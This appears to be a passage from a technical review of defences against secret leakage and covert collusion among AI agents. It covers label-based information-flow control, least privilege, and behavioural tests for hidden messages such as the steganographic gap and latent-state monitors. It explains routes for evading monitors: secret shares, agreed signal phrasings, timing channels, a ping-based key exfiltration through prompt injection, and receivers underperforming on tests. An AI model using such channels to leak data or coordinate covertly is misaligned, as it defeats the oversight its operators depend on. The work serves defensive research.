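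Restarting a conversation resets NIMBUS to zero. At just under 10 bits per conversation, 13 conversations would be enough to leak the whole key. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend one ledger per document that carries over from answer to answer. Such a ledger can hurt performance on some kinds of work. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a planning system that kept a budget for each data object across 58 tasks and withheld details once that budget ran out. Average planning quality fell by 0.8%, from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks, which used the same objects repeatedly, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

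Agents that know the same secret need a shared budget. If each of the four agents in the pipeline had its own 10 bits, together they could release 40 bits of the key. Adding up separate estimates would also miss leaks, because two shares of a secret each score zero alone even when together they reveal it. The ledger has to use the combined history of all the agents' messages to calculate what each new message adds. It also has to reserve the bits before a message goes out, or two agents could use the same remaining bits at once.

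*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, suggests a simpler arrangement. Agents with access to private data have no outside connection and can only send short messages to a separate agent that has one. If these messages total k bytes, the outside agent can reveal at most 8k bits about the private data, however much it writes. The messages must have a fixed length, because a variable length could carry information. The system must also count or close every other route between the agents, including the timing and number of messages. *L3M* does not yet enforce such a limit on the information passed. Nobody has to estimate what a message means or track each agent separately, but even the smallest possible message, a single byte, can carry eight yes-or-no answers.

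## Can tracking the origin of information stop it leaving?

Estimating how much a message reveals is difficult, and even one bit is too much for a secret as small as the board's decision. A company can avoid the estimate by recording where information came from. Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label listing who may receive it, carries the label over to everything computed from that data, and checks it before anything leaves. In the software pipeline, this can stop the database key from leaving in any form, including as halves, secret shares or a choice between two phrasings. It also stops a lot of legitimate work, because anything a language model writes may depend on everything it has read and so inherits all of those labels.

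### How labels spread

Dorothy Denning set out the standard theory in 1976. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and information may flow only to a class that is at least as restrictive. Something computed from two sources gets the least restrictive class that respects the limits on both. Denning required such a class to exist for every pair of classes, so the classes form a lattice. A program can therefore work out the class of any result from the classes of its sources, without understanding the data.

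Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, use labels that list the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both. In the software pipeline, the coder's output becomes more restricted as it reads more:

| What the coder reads | Who may read that | Who may then read the coder's output |
|---|---|---|
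| A public manual | Anyone | Anyone |
| The contractor's specification | Company and contractor | Company and contractor |
| The database key | Company | Company |

After the third step, the system stops everything the coder addresses to the contractor, whatever the wording, because it doesn't compare the text with the key. If the coder splits the key into two halves, the system stops both. With secret shares, the coder could choose the random first share and send it before reading the key, while its output is still unrestricted. But that share is only a random number, and the system stops the second share, which depends on the key. The system also stops a phrasing whose meaning depends on a random bit the coder shares with the contractor, even though no monitor could have recognised such a phrasing from the messages.

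### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what a system of this kind should achieve. Under noninterference, nothing that an outsider observes depends on the secret. For a system that involves chance, the condition is

P(o | s, p) = P(o | s′, p)

for every possible observation o, every public input p, and any two values s and s′ that the secret could have. The mutual information between the secret and the observation is then zero. If o includes everything the contractor receives, the condition also rules out divided secrets.

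A language model with a secret in its context will rarely satisfy noninterference. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered PINs from supposedly random numbers because each PIN slightly shifted the model's probabilities. Štorek and colleagues call noninterference too strong a target for agents because any token may weakly affect any later one.

The system around the model can still satisfy it by assuming that every output depends on every input and withholding each output from anyone who isn't allowed to read every input. It then doesn't matter what the model does with the secret or why. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends more generally that developers treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce the rules outside the model.

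### Keeping data out of the planner's context

But the contractor is supposed to receive a final report. All four agents read the shared context, so once the researcher has put the key there, the system restricts everything that later agents write, including the report. When labels spread this way, a strict system is secure but useless, because it can't release the report to the contractor.

FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by controlling what the planning model reads. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that FIDES keeps a two-part label for the confidentiality and trustworthiness of the planner's whole context. It updates the label whenever the planner reads something new, and checks each tool call against both this label and those of the call's arguments. FIDES can also give the planner a variable name in place of a tool's result. The planner could then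 pass the key to the database by name without reading it, and could still write to the contractor.

According to Kim and colleagues, FIDES applies two rules. An action may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data, and data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The first rule protects against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the second protects secrets. These rules work only if the data is labeled correctly, every tool call is checked, and someone can tell in advance what a tool will do. Predicting this is easy for sending an email but not for running a program.

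(Shim, Karim and colleagues, who built one of the newer systems, write that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model. Kim and colleagues, four of whom are also authors of FIDES, describe its rules as deterministic, and the account by Girrens and Wang fits that.)

### SPA and data that persists

An agent that stores data from earlier requests needs to keep the labels showing where the data came from for as long as it keeps the data. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent no longer has the label showing that the account number came from an untrusted document, it sends the money to the attacker.

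SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker tracks the labels through the plan. If any tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. It stores results with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each result, so a malicious instruction in an invoice can't influence a later plan.

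SPA keeps data away from any tool whose rules forbid that data, even several requests later. This protection depends on an administrator having set the labels and each tool's rules correctly, and on the user's request being trustworthy.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on 97 tasks and 949 attempts at prompt injection. Turning on the label checks lowered successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, and completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spread each task over several requests, attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. (In two of the remaining attacks, SPA had already rejected the plan, so the benchmark probably scored them wrongly.)

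Fixing the plan in advance therefore provided nearly all the security in these tests. The labels added little and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, which is a poor trade-off against this attack. But most rejections came from the trust rule, because many ordinary tasks use something from an outside source in an important action. The results don't show how many plans a check for confidentiality alone would reject, or how SPA would deal with an agent that is trying to leak information.

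### FlowSeal's two layers

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) deals with label spread by adding a judge. Its system, FlowSeal, has a cooperative layer, which tells the agent about the protected records and lets it ask the owner for permission to share them. It also has a mandatory layer, a program outside the model that intercepts every attempt to send or share something. If the recipient lacks permission for a record that could have influenced the text, the program gives the text and the protected records to the judge, a separate language model that answers only "safe" or "blocked".

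Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this judge wrongly answers "safe". The proof assumes that the program intercepts every route out. It doesn't establish how often the judge is wrong, so security in practice has to be tested by experiment.

They used 105 scenarios in which an outsider tries to get private facts, such as a diagnosis, from someone's agent. In the most effective of their three new attacks, the outsider gave the agent a list that mixed true and invented facts and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent never wrote anything sensitive, but whatever it left on the list was true. When the only defence was a detailed prompt about checking identity and consent, this attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive facts. FlowSeal reduced that to 2.3%, and it reduced the rates for the other two attacks from 52.2% to 0.5% and from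 43.8% to 2.2%. Agents also completed 72.4% of harmless requests with FlowSeal, compared with 44.7% with only the prompt.

A further experiment shows how much FlowSeal depends on the judge. When Shim and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that always answered "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless requests. This is the effect of label spread alone, because the agent had access to protected records and every recipient was unauthorised. With a rule that always answered "safe", one of the attacks leaked 24.9% of the sensitive facts, compared with 0.5% for the full system.

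The FlowSeal paper's results don't support its claim that the cooperative layer is not critical to security. Removing the instructions that told the agent how the protection works raised leakage from 0.5% to 8.8%, so the judge evidently misses a good deal when the agent is less careful. FlowSeal also obstructed sharing that the owner wanted. When owners were ready to consent, the agent delivered the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences.

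The judge compares one text at a time with the protected records, which brings back the weakness that strict labels remove. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that someone could split a fact over several messages that each look innocent. A random share would look unrelated to the key, and an ordinary phrasing would look unrelated to the memo. FlowSeal also assumes that the agent is honest but has been misled, so its good results do not apply to strategic leakage.

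### Flowsh and running programs

Coding agents do much of their work in a shell, a text interface for running programs, where one short command can open hundreds of files. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to track labels in the shell. A monitor in the operating system records which files a command opens, and a proxy intercepts its network connections. Flowsh combines the labels of these inputs with the label of the agent's context. It stores the result with every file the command writes, so the restriction still applies if another agent opens the file later.

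Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then checks them together. It has to check network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall them. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, since the address can contain a message. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read the web but managed to communicate by writing to a public wiki.

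When an action breaks a rule, Flowsh can ask a person to approve it. Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 programming tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each task three times. In their attacks, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it read the planted text. This worst-case assumption means the results don't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. The table shows these results alongside those for SPA. The baseline for Flowsh is a sandbox that permits everything.

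| Test | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels | Attacks that succeeded without labels | Attacks that succeeded with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, separate requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Flowsh, office tasks, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Flowsh, office tasks, no approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% | 100% | 0% |
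| Flowsh, programming tasks, no approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The permissive sandbox in the third row prevented the attacks only by requesting approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. It made 6.7 requests per completed task, compared with 1.2 for Flowsh. On the programming tasks, the figures were 9.7 and 0.4.

Without approvals, Flowsh lowered completion almost only on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. It completed 6 of 27 such office runs and all 24 of the others. Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler system that tracks labels only in the agent's context and assumes the worst about every shell command. It completed 35.3% of the office runs and 21.3% of the programming runs. Tracking what each command does therefore allows much of the work that the simpler system would block.

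The zero in the last column applies only to the policy that Kim and colleagues tested, which lets confidential data go anywhere as long as the agent has read only trusted data. This makes sense against prompt injection, because no outsider can have influenced the decision to send the data, but it gives no protection against an agent with its own objective. In the software pipeline, the key and the memo are both trusted company files, so this policy would let the coder send either to the contractor.

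Kim and colleagues point out that a company can remove the exception. Flowsh would then catch such leaks too, but it would require approval more often, and agents would complete fewer tasks when nobody is there to approve. They didn't measure how large these changes would be, which is what matters most for strategic leakage.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

The coder may have read the key hours ago and be writing something that has nothing to do with it. If a company could tell which inputs influenced an output, it could restrict far less. Štorek and colleagues designed GIF for this purpose. Its score sums up how strongly small nudges to a passage inside the model shift the probabilities of the next token:

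GIF = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …].

Here τ is the size of the nudges, and each λ measures how sensitive the probabilities are to a nudge in one direction. A passage that hardly affects the next token has small values of λ and a score near zero.

Štorek and colleagues prove that this score is "locally sound", which means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches zero.

U is the random nudge, Y is the next token, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee covers only one passage in one fixed prompt and one token of output, and it gives no figure for the error at a given nudge size. It also doesn't cover a secret that slightly influences every word of a long report.

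The working system departs further from the theorem. It ranks the passages with an estimate that takes less computation, then shows the top one to three to a language model, which decides whether to allow the action. On two prompt injection benchmarks, a judge model that saw only the top passage used 27 to 37% as many tokens as one that read everything, and was about as accurate or more accurate.

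GIF was less successful with private information than with planted instructions. Štorek and colleagues used the benchmarks' own marking of the relevant passages to measure how well GIF's rankings separated runs with a violation from runs without one. For planted instructions, the average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the benchmark and on how many top-ranked tokens they counted. For private information, it was between 0.64 and 0.75.

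Lifting the restriction from outputs with a low score would allow small leaks. A company might accept small leaks of a long random key, but the memo contains only one bit that matters, and a faint influence on many words could reveal it.

Kim and colleagues describe earlier systems that use a guess about relevance more safely. These systems remove restricted inputs from the context if the next output seems not to need them. The model then writes without those inputs, so the less restrictive label is correct even if the guess was wrong. A wrong guess makes the output worse but does not reveal the secret.

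### Ways around the labels

Useful systems need exceptions because companies sometimes have to release something derived from a secret, which security researchers call declassification. In Kim and colleagues' tests with approvals, an ideal approver refused exactly the actions that the attack had influenced. Real people are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

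If the coder's report contains a phrasing that the agents have agreed to use as a signal, even a person who reads it closely will see an ordinary report and approve it. Approving only a fixed form, such as a status code, would be safer because it limits how much information each release can carry.

Secrets can also affect which actions an agent takes. Suppose the researcher reads the board memo and starts a second agent only if the owners plan to sell. The new agent has read nothing confidential and copies nothing from the memo, but the contractor can learn the decision from the fact that it exists. A correct system must therefore label an action according to the conditions that led to it as well as the data it uses. SPA does this for every branch and loop in a plan:

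label of a step = labels of its inputs, combined with the labels of the conditions it depends on.

SPA checks both branches of a condition before anything runs, so whether it rejects a plan depends on the labels and not on which branch the secret would select. Systems that assign labels while a program runs have a harder problem, because blocking a message can reveal information. If an agent opens a restricted file only when the answer is yes, and opening the file causes its next message to be blocked, the recipient can infer the answer from whether that message arrives.

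Timing raises similar difficulties. An agent that has read nothing confidential might write the contractor's report but have to wait for the coder to finish. If the coder takes longer when the memo reads yes, the delay reveals the decision. A strict system could treat the coder's "finished" signal as confidential, but that would restrict the report again. Sending the report at a fixed hour would close this channel but slow the pipeline. Girrens and Wang exclude low-level side channels from the attacks they consider, and Shim and colleagues exclude side channels such as patterns in network traffic.

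All these systems also require complete mediation, which means that every route out passes through the check. Exempting a single command can be enough to cause a leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attributes it to excessive access and a failure to control where information flowed. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running "ping", which tests whether a computer is reachable. Ping looks up the address it is given, and the lookup sends that address over the internet. Hidden instructions in a code file could therefore make the agent leak access keys by including them in an address.

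Flowsh avoids such gaps by allowing only the channels it monitors. Programs can't make direct address lookups of this kind, exchange messages with programs outside the command, or keep running after the command ends. The last restriction accounted for 21 of the 86 programming runs that failed when approvals were available, because those tasks needed a program to keep running in the background.

### Facts that are secret only in combination

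A hiring freeze, an early audit and a new law firm can together reveal the sale, even though the contractor is allowed to know about each one. Labels of the kind described so far can't permit the contractor to read each fact but not the combination. By Denning's rule, anyone who may read all three facts may also read anything derived from them, because the label of the combination depends only on who may read each fact, not on what the facts reveal together.

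In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed the Chinese Wall policy for a related problem, in which consultants advise competing firms. Under the policy, a consultant may start with any bank's files but may not then open another bank's. The consultant can still open an oil company's files, because oil companies and banks do not compete. Permission therefore depends on what the consultant has already seen, so the order of requests affects the result.

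The software company could treat the three facts about the sale like competing banks. The contractor may learn any one of them, and the system then withholds the other two. With the same odds as before, the contractor's estimate of the chance of a sale stops at 25% instead of reaching 75%. The company could also allow two facts and accept an estimate of 50%, or make one fact confidential from the start.

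The system has to track where information is copied as well as who has read it. Brewer and Nash considered two consultants who work for different banks and the same oil company. If the first could copy notes about one bank into the oil company's files, the second could read them there. They therefore also restricted what a consultant may write. The pipeline's shared context creates the same risk, since an agent that never opened the audit file may have read about it there. The system must count a fact as disclosed no matter which agent passes it on.

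The policy has the same weaknesses as a checklist, since someone must list the dangerous sets in advance and the contractor may learn a fact elsewhere. A refusal can also leak information. If the company groups these three facts only when it is planning a sale, then letting a contractor read about the audit but not the law firm hints at the sale. To satisfy noninterference, the company would have to group the facts even when it has no plans to sell.

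### Keeping the secret from the agent

Labels matter only once an agent has access to information it must not pass on. The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the access its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this and related principles to eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, and the paper lists excessive access as a cause in six.

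If the researcher can't open the board memo, no agent can reveal its contents through wording, timing or any other means. The researcher needed a configuration file, so the company would lose nothing by restricting the search to the folder that contains it. This protects even a one-bit secret, and nobody has to understand the agents' messages. The protection covers only what the agents can't learn elsewhere. An agent with access to the hiring plans, the audit schedule and the supplier list may infer the sale without the memo.

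The key is harder to withhold because the coder's program has to use it. The company can have a separate program hold the key and log in on the coder's behalf, so the key never enters the model's context. The coder could then no longer reveal the key, but it could still use the connection to copy customer records. The login should therefore give access only to the tables the task requires, and anything the coder reads there needs its own label.

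It can also be hard to decide what a task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the agent has read comments from strangers, and these could influence any decision it makes about its own access. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and working out the permissions again from the new request. That is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned so far.

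## Can covert coordination be detected from its effects on behaviour?

A company can look for covert coordination in what agents do, because a hidden message is useful only if it changes its receiver's behaviour. Restricting what agents can read and send does not show whether they are coordinating, and their messages may not show it either. For example, a phrasing that only the contractor can interpret looks innocent to a monitor, but the contractor presumably wants the information in order to act on it.

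Detecting covert coordination from its effects on behaviour works well in experiments where researchers can rerun the receiving agent with a different message. It works much less well when a company can only observe, when the receiving agent acts after a delay, or when that agent belongs to someone else.

### Changing one message at a time

Researchers who train agents to invent their own languages found early on that an agent's messages can depend on what it knows even when no other agent uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) therefore recommends changing the message, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the receiver's next action changes.

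*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, describes a measure called the causal influence of communication, which is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's next action. Suppose a tester sends the contractor phrasing A or phrasing B at random. The influence is 0.53 bits if the contractor buys shares 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and zero if it buys half the time after either. According to the survey, cutting off all messages and watching for worse results is not an adequate substitute. One reason may be that an agent used to getting messages can do badly without them, whatever they contained.

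Dineen and colleagues tested pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that had learned to signal one of four secrets. The receiver identified the secret from the original message 98.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell to 27.5% when it saw a standard reply instead, and to 26.2% when it saw the original message without its memory of earlier exchanges.

A message's effect on behaviour does not prove that it hides anything, because ordinary messages are also meant to affect what their recipients do. For example, if a coder reports that a program is ready, a contractor installs it. A useful test has to separate the effect of any hidden content from the effect of the open content.

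### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing two agents. The receiver may know how to decode the message. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task, with the message and without it, and the tester compares how much the message helped each of them:

usable information = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

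steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

normalised gap = steganographic gap / receiver's usable information

For example, the task might be to answer a yes-or-no question:

| | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 20 points and the normalised gap is two-thirds, so the sentinel gained only a third as much from the message as the receiver did. Testers can use a score other than accuracy. Strictly, the gap is defined by the best score that agents of each kind could achieve, which testers can only estimate.

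Estimating this gap takes many trials. With 100 independent trials in each of the four conditions, the margin of error would be about 19 points, so the tester could barely rule out a gap of zero. With 1,000 per condition, the margin would be about 6 points.

In the sale example, the contractor and the sentinel would each guess right half the time without the coder's report. With it, the contractor would always be right, while the sentinel would still be right half the time. The gap is 50 points and the normalised gap is 1, even though the report is perfectly hidden by Cachin's definition. The size of the secret doesn't affect the gap, which depends on how much the information helps. In Dineen and colleagues' test, the receiver without its memory can serve as the sentinel. With the message, the real receiver scored 73.8 points above guessing and the sentinel scored 1.2 points above, so the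 normalised gap was 0.98.

A company would still struggle to measure this for one real sale, because a single correct guess could be luck. It would have to give the coder many invented memos, half of them announcing a sale, and hope the coder treated them like the real memo.

### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure with codes they had planted. In most tests, one model was both sender and receiver. It wrote out its reasoning and later used that reasoning to answer a question.

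In the simplest test, the receiver read its own reasoning and the sentinel read a copy in which a simple cipher had scrambled some of the words. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with every word scrambled. This is a useful check of the arithmetic but little more, since the sentinel was the same model as the receiver and differed only in the text it read.

A more realistic test used reinforcement learning to train small models to replace certain words with code words while tracking a series of coin flips. One model learned a small codebook, another learned a larger codebook that included the small one, and a third learned no code.

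| Receiver's codebook | Sentinel's codebook | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | None | 0.92 |
| Large | Small | 0.29 |
| Small | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

The sentinel lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps were very different, so a tester has to measure what a sentinel understands and can't infer it from how many code words it lacks.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a larger model to covertly encode loan applicants' nationality in summaries of their applications. Nationality fully determined the loan decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. They tried six codes, two each based on formatting, wording and meaning, and the receiver predicted the decision correctly every time with all six. They then measured whether the gap survived when another model rewrote the summaries.

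| Where the code was | Gap in the original (points) | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting, second code | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording, first code | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording, second code | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning, first code | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning, second code | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The gap was positive for all six codes. Rewriting hardly affected the codes based on meaning, because a faithful rewrite has to preserve the meaning. Heavy rewriting also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, for example by turning a yearly expense into a monthly one. Rewriting is therefore a poor test for hidden messages, because a lower score afterwards could mean that it removed either a code or facts.

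One of these gaps came partly from unfamiliar style rather than hidden information. The sentinel had learned from ordinary summaries, and the style of the first formatting code lowered its accuracy. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so unfamiliar style accounted for about a third of the 52-point gap.

### Choosing the sentinel

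A sentinel that is too weak can make innocent messages look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues give a simple proof in which a message contains an openly readable but noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. The receiver uses the clue to answer correctly 69% of the time, while the sentinel can't use it and stays at 50%. This produces a 19-point gap even though nobody has hidden anything.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the cipher test, a smaller sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap when few words were scrambled, because it was worse at the questions on its own and so had more to gain from another model's reasoning.

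Making the sentinel more capable can help it break the code. In the coin-flip test, sentinels with more time to reason worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank. This helps the defender, because a monitor can now read the message.

A sentinel that is a copy of the receiver has the same abilities, but it may also share the receiver's habits. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a sender describes a target to a separate copy of the same model, which has to identify it without any prior agreement. The study attributes successful coordination to tendencies that the copies probably acquired in training, and these could also help a copy used as a sentinel decode a signal. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher, the gap between receiver and sentinel was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with sentinels based on GPT-5, perhaps because of shared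 habits or because GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. They recommend testing several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with strong sentinels is better evidence of a private code.

A message that both agents can decode produces no positive gap. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write more favourable summaries of applicants of one nationality. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted the loan decision from the summary about 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1, because the sentinel had gained twice as much as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues reasonably say that this is not steganography, since anyone can read the tone. But a company that wants to protect a secret would still have a leak, so it should measure how much the sentinel learns as well as the gap.

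### Choosing the task

The result also depends on what the tester asks the agents to do. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in mathematical reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the question, but it grew sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, because that information was in the words.

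Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a hidden message can exist that helps with none of them but helps with another task. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning hides anything at all. It matters less for the software company, which knows what it wants to protect and can ask the receiver whether there will be a sale.

Another of their proofs matters more for divided secrets. Suppose the coder's message is one of two shares of a secret, and the contractor will receive the other tomorrow. If the company tests the contractor today, the gap is zero. If the test includes the second share, the gap is positive. The test must therefore give the contractor everything the contractor will have when it acts, including information that looks irrelevant.

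A receiver could also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in most evaluations, because the receiver has to perform about as well as a sentinel it may know nothing about. Completely ignoring an obviously useful message would look odd. They don't test this argument, and they note that models are getting better at recognising evaluations.

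### When agents exchange hidden states

In some newer systems, one model passes its internal state directly to another instead of sending text. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, cite comparisons in which this used 50 to 80% fewer tokens and ran three to seven times faster. A transcript of such a system contains the agents' actions but not what they passed to each other.

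Kaur and colleagues' system, Verifiable Latent Alignments, records each hidden state and links it to the receiver's next public action. It then applies three tests:

- The anomaly test measures how far the state is from the states in harmless exchanges.
- The influence test compares the receiver's probabilities for each action with those in a matched run, preferably one in which the state never arrived.
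- The feature test uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into a small number of features, to look for features that are rare or absent in harmless exchanges.

The system applies the tests in this order so that a merely unusual state does not trigger a full alarm. It learns what is normal from harmless exchanges, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Kaur and colleagues tried it in a simulated auction in which a cartel of bidders tries to keep prices low. If p is the distribution of the receiver's bids with the hidden state and q the distribution in the matched run, the influence score is

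max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 × D(p‖q),

where D is the relative entropy. Suppose a bidder can bid 100 or 120. Without the hidden state, both are equally likely, but with it the bidder chooses 100 nine times out of ten. The average bid falls from 110 to 102, which contributes 8 to the score. The relative entropy is 0.37 in natural-log units and contributes another 1.8. This second term picks up changes in behaviour that leave the average bid the same.

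The experiment's matched conditions help show what caused the low bids:

| Condition | Do the bidders aim to collude? | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | No hidden state |
| Neutral | No | An ordinary hidden state |
| Text collusion | Yes, openly | An ordinary hidden state |
| Hidden collusion | Yes | A hidden state with a planted code |
| Replacement | Yes | An ordinary state in place of the code |
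| Blocked | Yes | No hidden state |

If the low bids disappear when the experimenters block the state but leave the sender's aim unchanged, the state probably caused them.

The full monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 when the sender and receiver came from the same model family, and 0.854 when they came from different families. The four models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The positive cases included collusion in open text as well as hidden collusion, so neither figure measures how well the monitor detects hidden collusion alone.

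A separate experiment with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, counted only hidden collusion as positive. The full monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000, depending on the number of bidders and the size of the cartel. The influence test alone scored 1.000 in every setting, while the anomaly test scored between 0.500 and 0.667. The monitor's performance therefore seems to come almost entirely from the influence test's comparison of behaviour. But the experiment was easier than these scores suggest, because the harmless cases included blocked runs, which the influence test uses as its reference and should therefore score as zero automatically.

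Kaur and colleagues also told the receiver to expect a private state and work out the strategic intent. They had optimised the code in advance to produce low bids. The experiment shows that comparing matched runs can detect a strong planted signal. It does not show that agents would develop such a signal themselves, or that the monitor would detect a weaker one.

Rerunning the colluding senders with neutral instructions and giving the receivers the resulting states completely restored the baseline distribution of bids. This holds by construction, because the same neutral runs defined the baseline. Merely instructing the colluding agents to act independently removed 12.4% of the difference from that baseline.

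### When the agents have different owners

A company can't usually rerun an agent that belongs to someone else or read its internal state. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation. It uses only the messages, tool calls and times that an outsider can observe, and combines five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes, such as who wins a contract, over many runs;
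- a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' identities to see whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes is unusual;
- differences between an agent's wording and normal wording in the same context;
- patterns in the timing and frequency of actions;
- patterns in the order and content of tool calls.

For the permutation test, suppose a supplier uses one of two wordings in each of 20 auctions, and its choice correctly predicts whether another supplier will win in 18 of them. Each wording and each outcome occurs ten times. Randomly shuffling the pairings would give ten matches on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The observed 18 matches are 3.5 standard deviations above that average, which would be very unlikely by chance.

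The detector sets its alarm threshold on runs without collusion to keep the false alarm rate at 1% or 0.1%. Ghanem also designed an experiment in which the colluding agents keep changing how they communicate to avoid detection, but labels all the figures for it as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced by real measurements. The figures show the detector losing much of its power over eight rounds, but they are not evidence of how well it works or how quickly agents could adapt to it.

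The paper's mathematical limit doesn't depend on these figures. If α is the false alarm rate and ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, then

share of collusion detected ≤ α + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 in natural-log units and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, and the messages are independent enough that ε also falls to a quarter of its value, the limit is 3.5%.

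Ghanem concludes that hidden communication can always be slow enough to escape such a monitor. That is right for a fixed number of observations, but if each session adds an independent 0.005, then after 400 sessions the bound no longer rules out perfect detection. Ghanem therefore suggests linking each agent's records across sessions.

The limit also applies only to monitors that watch without interfering, so the steganographic gap can reveal a message that is perfectly hidden from them.

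### Coordination without a hidden message

Agents can also coordinate without sending each other anything secret. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's previous prices but couldn't communicate. With two firms, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. All three proprietary models in the study kept profits above the competitive level, even with three firms.

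This may harm customers, but there is no hidden message to find. The prices are public, and a sentinel could read them as easily as a competitor could, so a regulator would have to look for the high prices themselves.

To find out who was responding to whom, Lee and Park used Granger causality, which tests whether one series helps predict the next value of another. The method assumes that no unobserved cause affects both series. That is reasonable in their simulation, where costs are fixed and the program logs everything the agents respond to. In a real market, a rise in raw material costs could make two firms raise prices one after the other, and the second would seem to be following the first. Similarly, the contractor might buy shares after the coder's report because both had reacted to the same news.

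Matched controls can rule out explanations like this, but they have to differ from the suspicious case in the right way. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows how easy this is to get wrong. In its experiments, groups of three to eight agents discussed a case and voted, with some agents secretly instructed to push for an unfair option. The controls included agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason, agents that openly preferred the unfair option, and agents that refused an instruction to collude.

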